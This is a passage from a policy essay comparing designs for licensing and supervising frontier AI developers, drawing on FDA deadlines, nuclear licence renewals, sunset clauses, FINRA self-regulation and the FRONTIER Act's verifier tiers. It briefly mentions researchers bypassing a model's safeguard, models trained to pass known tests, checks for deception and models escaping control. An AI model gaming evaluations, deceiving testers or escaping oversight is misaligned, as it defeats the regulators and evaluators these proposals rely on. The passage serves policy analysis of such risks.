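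Comparisons of drugs from before and after 1992 also disagree. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of warnings in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* found that warnings and withdrawals together rose from 21.2 to 26.7 per 100 drugs, but could not establish the cause. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the deadlines, because clinical trials and side-effect monitoring also changed.

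Regulators may hurry even without a legal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.6 percent of drug approvals in their international sample came in December, more than double the share of an average month. Drugs approved in these year-end rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues suggest a second review, before sale, for some drugs approved in busy periods. They also warn that faster approval may do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious, which they cannot determine from their data.

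An AI licensing agency would probably need deadlines, since a developer that waited two years for a decision might never be able to sell its model. But the agency should be able to take longer over a difficult case without losing money. The draft PDUFA letter would let the FDA extend a goal date once at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

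### Renewing a reactor licence

Congress chose the 40-year limit on reactor licences mainly for financial and antitrust reasons, not because engineers expected reactors to wear out at that age. The NRC can renew a licence for up to 20 years at a time. When it reviews a renewal, it concentrates on how the owner will manage ageing pipes, cables and concrete. It does not reopen the whole design, because its inspectors are supposed to check everything else continuously.

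An owner who applies to renew a reactor's licence at least five years before it expires can keep running the reactor until the NRC decides. At Indian Point, near New York City, one reactor ran for five years after its licence expired in September 2013, while New York State and environmental groups contested the renewal. The state had no authority to license the reactor, but the renewal gave it bargaining power. In January 2017 the owner agreed to close the plant by 2021, and the state dropped its objections. The NRC then renewed the licences, but the plant still closed.

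An advisory committee's charter lasts two years, but the agency can usually renew it simply by deciding that it still wants the committee and filing a new charter. Congress created the reactor safeguards committee by statute, so it does not end when its charter expires, but the NRC must still file a new charter for the committee to keep working.

A short term therefore does not guarantee a serious review. At Indian Point, opponents could demand a hearing and present evidence, but outsiders have no comparable right when an agency renews a charter.

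### Adding end dates to energy rules

In April 2025 President Trump ordered ten agencies and offices to put end dates on their energy rules. Under the White House's *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, existing rules would end after one year and new ones after no more than five. An agency can extend a rule as often as it likes, for up to five years at a time, but must first invite public comment on the rule's costs and benefits. The order exempts "regulatory permitting regimes authorized by statute".

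The NRC counted its standards for licence holders as part of a permitting regime and concluded that this exemption covered the "vast majority" of its rules. *The Sunset Rule* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025) added end dates mainly to rules that were unused or duplicated others, including a fast-track hearing procedure that nobody had ever used and an early review process for reactor sites that applicants last used in the 1970s. These rules will end on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends them.

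A more important rule on the list requires designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large aircraft hit the plant. The NRC argued that the assessment was not necessary for adequate protection, cost more than it was worth and addressed dangers similar to those covered by newer rules.

The NRC had used its quick procedure for uncontroversial rules, but some of the 11 comments it received raised serious objections to giving the aircraft impact assessment rule an end date. It withdrew that end date in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), while the others took effect. In April it answered the objections and restored the end date (Nuclear News, *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*, 2026). The aircraft rule will now lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC decides to keep it.

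The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission and gas pipelines, put end dates on 53 rules in October 2025, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Sunsets 53 Regulations in Response to April Executive Order* (2025). McCarter & English's *New Executive Order Seeks to Sunset Key Energy Regulations* warned that uncertainty about which rules would survive might discourage investment. That would be a serious problem for a power plant meant to run for decades. The exemption at the NRC has largely avoided this problem by leaving the main licensing standards in place.

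### What an end date changes

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that temporary legislation is useful when legislators know little about a problem, because they can try a policy for a few years and then decide its future with better information. The end date also forces them to reconsider the policy, whereas a permanent law can survive for decades because nobody has the time to revise it.

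An end date also means that a law's supporters must assemble a majority to keep it, whereas a permanent law stays in force unless its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it. Opponents of a temporary law only have to block or delay the renewal vote. In Congress, where a committee chair or a minority of senators can hold up a bill, this gives considerable bargaining power to anyone who would benefit if the law ended.

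A sunset clause can even help people who don't want the law to end. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) compares Trump's order with Texas's sunset law, which normally closes state agencies after 12 years unless the legislature continues them. In 2017 the state's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. He wanted to force a special session on two unrelated issues, property taxes and which public toilets transgender people could use. He got the session, and the legislature then renewed the board.

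The informational benefit depends on someone collecting the information in time. The draft PDUFA letter provides for an independent study of how the FDA handles first reviews, with an interim report by March 2030 and a final report by March 2032, six months before the agreement would end. Without such a study, legislators may know little more at renewal than when they passed the law.

### End dates in the AI proposals

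The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that this ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the federal office that would license private auditors of AI developers. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives no end date for the developers' duties to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits.

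This arrangement makes sense for safety. Developers would want the ban on state laws to continue, so they would have to persuade Congress after three years that the federal rules were working. If the federal duties expired while the ban was permanent, developers could escape both federal duties and state laws by blocking a renewal.

Under the first version of California's SB 813, which differs from the law the state eventually passed, the attorney general would have designated private organisations for three years at a time to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. A certifier that had approved a dangerous model would have had to explain that decision when it applied for another term.

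If the state refused to renew a certifier's approval, it would still need other certifiers to take over, and Europe ran short of certifiers when it tightened its rules for medical devices. Three years is also far too long for an individual model's certificate, because the model may change within weeks.

Representative Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to have their charters reapproved every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast. A company chartered in 2016, two years before OpenAI released its first GPT model, would not have come up for renewal until 2026. Regulators would therefore have to address most new dangers through inspections and approval of individual systems.

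For companies worth at least $1 billion, Congress would approve the charter. If it also had to vote on renewals, a company's future could depend on politics as much as on its safety record. In 1811 the Senate split evenly on whether to renew the charter of the first Bank of the United States, and the vice-president broke the tie against renewal. The country went to war with Britain the next year without a national bank, and Congress chartered a second one in 1816.

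### Should an AI licensing law lapse by default?

The case for giving a licensing law an end date is strongest while nobody knows which rules will work. A law written in 2027 might cover the wrong models or require tests that soon become useless, and the largest developers might later defend it because it keeps out competitors. A temporary law might also win votes from legislators who would reject a permanent one.

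The trade-off can be made more precise with invented figures. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the law turns out to be bad. If the law is permanent, Congress repeals it in only 20 percent of the cases where it is bad, and never repeals a good law. If the law is temporary, Congress always lets a bad one lapse but renews a good one only 90 percent of the time. The two kinds of mistake then have these probabilities:

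- A permanent law leaves bad rules in place: 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percent.
- A temporary law loses good rules: 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 percent.

The temporary law is better unless losing good rules does more than about five times as much harm as keeping bad ones. If Congress renewed only 70 percent of good laws, the threshold would fall below two. For a law meant to prevent a catastrophe, the harm from a lapse could easily exceed either threshold.

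Congress has let useful laws lapse. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had support in both parties, but it expired on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only for a short period. The Great American AI Act would extend it to 2035. If an AI licensing law lapsed for six weeks, a developer could release a model that the agency had been about to refuse, and if the developer published the weights, no later law could recall every copy.

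An approaching end date can also weaken an agency before the law lapses. Specialists may hesitate to join an office that could close in two years, and a developer might delay an expensive safety measure, hoping the requirement will disappear. PDUFA largely avoids the second problem because drug companies cannot sell a new drug without approval, so they want the law to keep paying for reviewers. BIO, one of the two associations that negotiated the latest agreement, has publicly urged Congress to renew PDUFA on time (BIO, 2026).

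It is therefore better to make the licence requirement permanent and put end dates on the parts of the law most likely to become outdated. The agency's technical rules, including the amount of computing that brings a model under the law, could lapse every two or three years unless the agency renewed them after public comment. An order suspending a dangerous model could last only a short time, but the power to issue one should not expire.

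If Congress will pass only a temporary licensing law, it should make any ban on state AI laws expire on the same day. Developers would then have a reason to support renewal, because they would face state regulation if they blocked it.

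## Supervised self-regulation on the FINRA model

In 2026 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, became the most cited model for an AI regulator. Like INPO in the nuclear industry, it relies on its members' money and expertise. But it can fine them or put them out of business, and a federal agency, the SEC, reviews its rules and penalties.

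AI companies wanted more predictable treatment from the government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was but had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had followed no rules, as TechCentral recounts. OpenAI then had to change its next model significantly before release. Officials privately admitted that they could not leave the industry entirely alone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

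### How FINRA works

Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA. Until 1983 a dealer could stay out of FINRA's forerunner, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), and have the SEC inspect it directly, but Congress ended that option. A firm that FINRA expels therefore usually has to leave the business. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees.

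FINRA writes its own rules and files them with the SEC. A minor change takes effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. In November 2026 FINRA used this route to amend a rule on restarting trading after a market-wide halt, according to the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page. A bigger change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which Thomas says often takes a few months. It can take longer, as it did for FINRA's fourth filing of 2026, which proposed to let brokers show projected returns to sophisticated investors. The SEC approved it on 15 October, after FINRA had amended it, as Legal 500's *FINRA Opens The Door To Projected Returns In Private Fund Marketing* (2026) reports.

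FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can make a firm repay its customers, fine it, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also bring its own case if FINRA fails to act.

Some of these powers are being challenged in court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. In October 2026 a broker asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its own hearings (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*). An AI body that could keep a model off the market would invite similar lawsuits.

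### The missing odd eighths

NASD's best-known failure involved the Nasdaq stock market, which it owned. Nasdaq dealers quoted a price at which they would buy each share and a higher price at which they would sell it, and they earned the difference. They quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded stocks and found that for 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8.

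This habit kept dealers' buying and selling prices at least a quarter of a dollar apart. Suppose the dealers in a stock all buy at $20 and sell at $20¼. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them again loses $250. If one dealer offered to sell at $20⅛, the investor would lose only $125, and that dealer would win customers from the others. Since hardly any dealers did this, Christie and Schultz suspected that they were cooperating to keep the prices apart.

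In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to police the market properly and that Nasdaq dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC made NASD accept 14 undertakings, including one to give the public and other outsiders substantial representation in its governance.

Two academics used price data to expose the pattern before either NASD, which ran the market, or the SEC, which supervised NASD, had done so. Outside researchers could not do the same for an unreleased AI model unless someone gave them access to it.

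### FINRA's request for an industry majority

FINRA's current board has ten seats for the industry, one for the chief executive and 11 to 14 for the public, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). The board itself appoints the public governors. Despite the public majority, the board again chose an industry executive as chair, Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*).

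On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. The SEC published a notice of the filing, SR-FINRA-2026-024, on 10 November. The new board would have 13 to 20 members (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement*, 2026). Public governors would hold 42 to 47 percent of the seats, not counting the chief executive's. Industry members could also hold majorities on the nominations and regulatory policy committees, but the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA is separately asking the SEC to release it from its 1996 undertaking on who sits on the board and its committees.

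FINRA argues that circumstances have changed because NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006. It also says that its professional staff control enforcement decisions, and that an industry majority would bring more expertise to the board. The first argument is only partly convincing. FINRA no longer has a stock market to protect, but the dealers influenced NASD partly because they were its members, and FINRA still regulates its own members.

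FINRA at least has to make this argument in public, and the SEC can reject it. The founders of an unsupervised AI body could change its board whenever they liked.

### Thomas's argument

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, published his proposal for an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. His argument runs as follows:

1. Competition punishes caution. A developer that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs for the next model. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because it saw no sense in keeping it while competitors raced ahead.
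2. Outside regulators know too little. Many details of how developers train and test models are secret, or known only to the people who do the work. Government pay and hiring rules make those people hard to recruit.
3. AI changes faster than legislatures and courts can make rules.
4. The worst harms may be irreversible and too large for any company to compensate, so someone has to intervene before release.
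5. A good regulator must therefore bind all the leading developers, use insiders' knowledge, revise its rules quickly and check models in advance.
6. A supervised SRO can do all four. Voluntary promises do not bind competitors, and lawsuits come too late. Other proposals either leave a gap or come to resemble a supervised SRO once their details are worked out.

Congress would require developers above a certain size to join the body, and might define that size by computing power, revenue or research spending. A new federal agency would approve the body's rules and have the final say on penalties. Each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and their safety researchers would help write the audit rules.

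Suppose a model scored above a set threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would have to submit further test results before releasing it. If the developer released the model without doing so, the self-regulatory body could suspend it and impose a fine. If the body did nothing, the supervising agency could sue.

The sixth premise is the weakest. An ordinary federal agency could also bind every developer and check models before release, and Congress could let it charge fees, as the NRC does, and pay higher salaries. An SRO's main advantage is therefore that insiders draft the rules and can revise them quickly. Thomas would let minor changes, such as updated benchmarks, take effect immediately. But if a new benchmark determines whether a model can go on sale, the agency would have good reason to review it first.

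The small number of members is another difficulty. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen and accepts that each would be very powerful, so he wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also thinks a small industry would be easier to watch, whereas the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of firms. Having fewer firms to watch may help the agency detect violations, but the Australian study of regulators suggests that it could also make the agency less willing to punish them.

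### The Hassabis proposal

The idea became prominent when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. It proposed a "Standards Body" that the federal government would oversee and industry would mostly pay for. The body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt weaker ones, such as those from most start-ups and universities.

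At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories, for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to be released in the United States. The body would update the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own and keep them from developers, who could otherwise train models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

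In his essay, Hassabis says only that the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He hoped to have the body running by the end of that year.

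Starting with voluntary tests makes sense while nobody knows which ones work. But Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, so the voluntary stage could last indefinitely. "Up to 30 days" also sets no minimum, so a developer could hand over a model two days before release and still comply.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the proposal. Amodei agreed with its direction but had already called for a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, as saying that voluntary compliance makes the result "only a suggestion, not a standard". The article also points out that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The government might bar an untested Chinese model from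 the US market, but people could still download it if its developer had published the weights.

### A body under the SEC

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. As Eastland and Cook describe it, a new AI regulator would report to the SEC. Technology companies and Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, would help set the safety standards. The report left open which tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

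The SEC has long supervised a private regulator, but it has never judged whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic were also privately held companies. Congress could choose another agency, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures dealers and the FTC supervises the horseracing Authority. Fortune (2026) nevertheless describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to SROs and oversee them. Congress would probably have to pass a law in any case, because the SEC's existing power over FINRA concerns securities.

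The White House did not adopt the plan. A draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

### The developers' own Standards Authority

The Frontier Model Forum could serve as a starting point for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded it in 2023 to work together on the risks of advanced AI, and by 2026 xAI was the only major American developer outside it. Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO" because it coordinates some risk management among its members, and he wants Congress to make it the official body. It currently has no legal powers or government supervisor, and membership is voluntary.

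Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to create a body based on Hassabis's idea without waiting for Congress. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on it. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would operate without government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and does not appear to have launched by early December.

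Stan reports that the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still undefined. Shared standards could still be useful, because auditors could compare results from different companies. But membership would be voluntary, so a developer that failed a test could leave, as a chemical company could leave Responsible Care. Thomas's main argument for an SRO was that compulsory membership would stop companies from undercutting more careful competitors, which a voluntary body cannot do.

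Smaller companies have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a few companies deciding who writes them. The misuse of the boiler code against Hydrolevel shows why his concern is reasonable. Thomas replies that developers already spend billions on frontier models, so the cost of complying would not keep newcomers out. This reply doesn't address the risk that the rules would favour one company's methods over another's.

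### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". As National Law Review explains, each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it could help with biological or chemical attacks or hack into systems.
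2. A separate team inside the company checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that managers act on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, includes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. It does suggest that Congress or regulators might later turn these steps into law.

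The third layer is the most promising but the least detailed. The accord does not specify what qualifies someone as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. It leaves the company to find its own auditor, an arrangement that produced widespread false reports in Gujarat. The fourth layer could help if directors are willing to delay a profitable model, but the accord includes no instructions for them to follow when an auditor finds a serious danger.

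The proposals differ most from FINRA in membership and sanctions:

| | FINRA | Thomas's design | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Compulsory | Compulsory for large developers | Voluntary at first, then a condition of US release | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| **Funding** | Industry fees | Industry fees | Mostly industry | Not announced | Not specified |
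| **Board** | Public majority, under review | A seat for each developer, plus independents | Independent majority | Not announced | A committee of each company's own board |
| **Who can overrule it** | SEC | New federal agency | Federal government, in a way not specified | No public body | Not applicable |
| **Checks** | Examinations by its own staff | Tests and audits | Tests before release | Standards for tests, and certified auditors | Company's own auditor |
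| **Strongest sanction** | Expulsion from the industry | Ban on operating | Eventually, no US release | Not announced | None |
| **Outside appeal** | SEC, then courts | New agency has the final say on penalties | Not specified | None announced | Not applicable |

Only Thomas's design keeps nearly everything that makes FINRA a regulator. The versions that developers and the White House pursued in the autumn drop compulsory membership and the public supervisor, the features that needed an act of Congress.

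### Would supervision make it slow?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in September 2026 that an AI version of FINRA would gradually become a federal agency. Under the original securities law of 1934, stock exchanges largely governed themselves. William Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the private bodies' rules and penalties.

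The trend may be continuing. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, the trade-tracking system that FINRA and the exchanges run together. The SEC concluded that sharing control among 29 owners had made the system hard to administer, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The system's operating costs once reached nearly $250 million a year.

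Cato argues that a loosely supervised private body could put a company out of business without being accountable to the public, while tight supervision would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Cato would therefore split the job among several private bodies, each under an agency that knows its field. The federal cybersecurity agency might supervise one and the health department another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, would decide which models count as frontier and set minimum standards.

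The history is less damaging to FINRA than Cato suggests. Cato accepts that some of the growth in federal power was justified, and NASD's failure over odd eighths shows what can happen when supervision is weak. Splitting the work among several bodies would also be awkward for general-purpose models, because the same model might be good at both hacking and biology and its developer would need to satisfy several of them. No existing agency specialises in models that escape their developers' control. Cato also warns that developers might look for the most lenient body.

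Its other suggestion is easier to adopt. Private bodies could write standards, run tests and conduct audits, while a federal agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to demand information, impose a penalty or stop a release. The agency would then handle only a few cases, while the private bodies could keep updating their tests.

### Who pays, and who gets access

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), accepts that a body like FINRA could work but objects to several features of the early proposals. Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The paper compares industry funding to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the banks' own investments.

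The comparison with credit rating agencies fits the White House accord better than it fits FINRA. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, whereas a brokerage cannot switch from FINRA to a competitor or refuse to pay its fees. Each of FINRA's 3,000 members also supplies only a small part of its income. If a dozen AI developers funded their regulator, losing one could sharply reduce its budget, unless the law made payment compulsory.

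Nguyen and colleagues propose that governments or other neutral funders pay for the standards that define a safe model, while developers pay for shared testing tools and independent institutions carry out the evaluations. Public interest groups and allied governments would also have seats, partly because regulators in Europe and Asia might otherwise ignore the results. This arrangement would make it harder for developers to influence the standards, but someone would have to raise the neutral funding every year, a problem FINRA avoids by charging its members.

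Nguyen and colleagues also point out that FINRA has never had to deal with military secrets. An AI evaluator might discover that a model could break into important computer systems, and it would have early access to every leading company's models, so foreign spies would try hard to get in. Nguyen and colleagues want rules for classified findings in place before an evaluator makes one. The public would see general ratings, the developer would get the detailed findings, and only people with security clearance would see the most dangerous results.

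Finally, they would tie each developer's payments to several years of access, including access to models it uses only internally. Developers currently give evaluators access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can stop whenever they like. A multi-year contract would make it harder for a company to shut out an evaluator after a bad result, though it would bind only the companies that signed it.

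## The laws and bills that would license AI verifiers or AI models

The main AI safety bills before Congress in late 2026 all provide for some check on developers, but they differ over who would need the government's permission. The government could license any of the following:

- The **verifier**. A developer must hire a licensed outside body to assess its safeguards, but it can release a model without anyone's approval.
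- The **model**. A developer must wait until an agency has approved a model, as a drug company waits for the FDA.
- The **company**. A firm needs permission to be in the AI business at all, as a bank needs a charter.

Suppose an outside tester finds that a finished model could help someone make a nerve agent. If the law licenses only testers, the tester reports the danger, but the developer can still release the model unless an official intervenes. If the law licenses models, the developer cannot release it until an official approves it. A slow or understaffed agency therefore leaves a dangerous model on sale when only testers are licensed, and keeps a harmless one off the market when models need a licence.

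### Approval without a licensing law

By mid-2026 the US government was deciding whether some models could be sold. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security. It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and OpenAI had to change its next model before releasing it.

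These interventions had much the same effect as refusing a licence, but without the usual protections. No statute set out which test the companies had to pass, how long a review could last or where they could appeal. Officials could act overnight, which would matter in a real emergency, but they could also stop a model for a poor reason. This helps explain why some developers now want a law, which would limit the government's power over them as well as their own freedom.

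### From regulatory markets to California's SB 813

The idea of licensing verifiers comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which developed a proposal they had first made in 2019, they described a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
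2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve that result.
3. Each company must buy the services of a private regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The private regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper and less burdensome methods.
5. The government checks the results, and takes away the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

Under this system, officials can judge a verifier of self-driving cars by counting crashes, even if they don't know how best to test the cars. Judging verifiers by results is much harder for frontier AI, because a catastrophe may never happen or may happen only once, so a lax verifier could keep its licence for years. Companies would also choose their own regulators, an arrangement that helped medical device makers find lenient certifiers in Europe. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and rely on the government to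 prevent it.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary scheme in 2025. The government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give developers a financial reason to accept outside scrutiny.

State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as a similar bargain, but the version Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 was much weaker. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, describes a voluntary scheme under California's Government Operations Agency. The agency will set requirements for independent verification organisations (IVOs), including expertise, sound methods and independence from the companies they assess. It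 will also convene working groups to hear from interested parties about safety standards. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the rules are due by 2028.

The most important provision that legislators removed was the liability shield. If a certified model helped a customer plan a poisoning and a victim sued the developer, the first version of the bill would have let the developer use its certificate as a defence. The law as signed provides no special defence, although the developer could still offer the assessment as evidence that it had been careful.

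Dropping the liability shield protects victims from mistakes by verifiers with no track record. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a separate blueprint for regulation, argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, would give a developer's other duties consequences. But the shield was also the main reason for developers to volunteer. Without it, participation will probably depend on whether insurers, large customers or government buyers ask for an assessment. Even if few developers join, California will have to define what makes a verifier independent and competent, and Congress could borrow that definition.

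### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

A federal bill would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after releasing the much longer draft from which they took it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it:

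| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in the past 36 months | Register, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, hire an auditor every year, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
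| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

The framework must deal with catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

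The tiers have two gaps. First, a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to leave the bottom tier, so a laboratory that spent $12 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would stay there, with no audit and no IVO. Second, the Commerce Department may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better algorithms let someone train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

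### Auditors and verifiers

The yearly auditor would check whether the developer has followed its own framework, while the IVO would check whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promised to test its models for biological dangers once a year, and did so, would pass the audit, but an IVO could object that yearly testing is too infrequent for a model that changes every month. A check like the IVO's might have helped at Jensen Farms, where the auditor followed a checklist that gave no weight to the missing disinfectant.

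The FRONTIER Act sets out how an IVO would work:

1. An organisation sends its proposed tests and methods to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. She must find that the methods are adequate and that the organisation is independent of the AI industry before she licenses it.
2. A very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
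3. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any faults. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether this is enough, and the developer must pass that opinion on to the Under Secretary.
5. If an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must send a new report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

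Reporting to both parties at once would stop a developer from hiding a bad result the way the Peanut Corporation of America hid its laboratory tests. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. Similar checks were part of the reform that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, but the researchers there chose at random which readings to repeat, and the bill doesn't require random checks.

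The developer would still choose its IVO. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules, and to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned of the fault and the developer failed to fix it. But victims of a disaster could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The first version of SB 813 would have shielded developers instead. Immunity for IVOs has a practical justification, since a small testing organisation could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But it also removes the threat of lawsuits like the one TÜV Rheinland eventually lost over its work for PIP.

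An IVO could not block a release. The verification part of the bill sets fines for breaches such as refusing access, failing to report or misleading the Under Secretary. It does not expressly fine a developer that reports honestly but ignores the IVO's advice, although the Under Secretary's regulations might.

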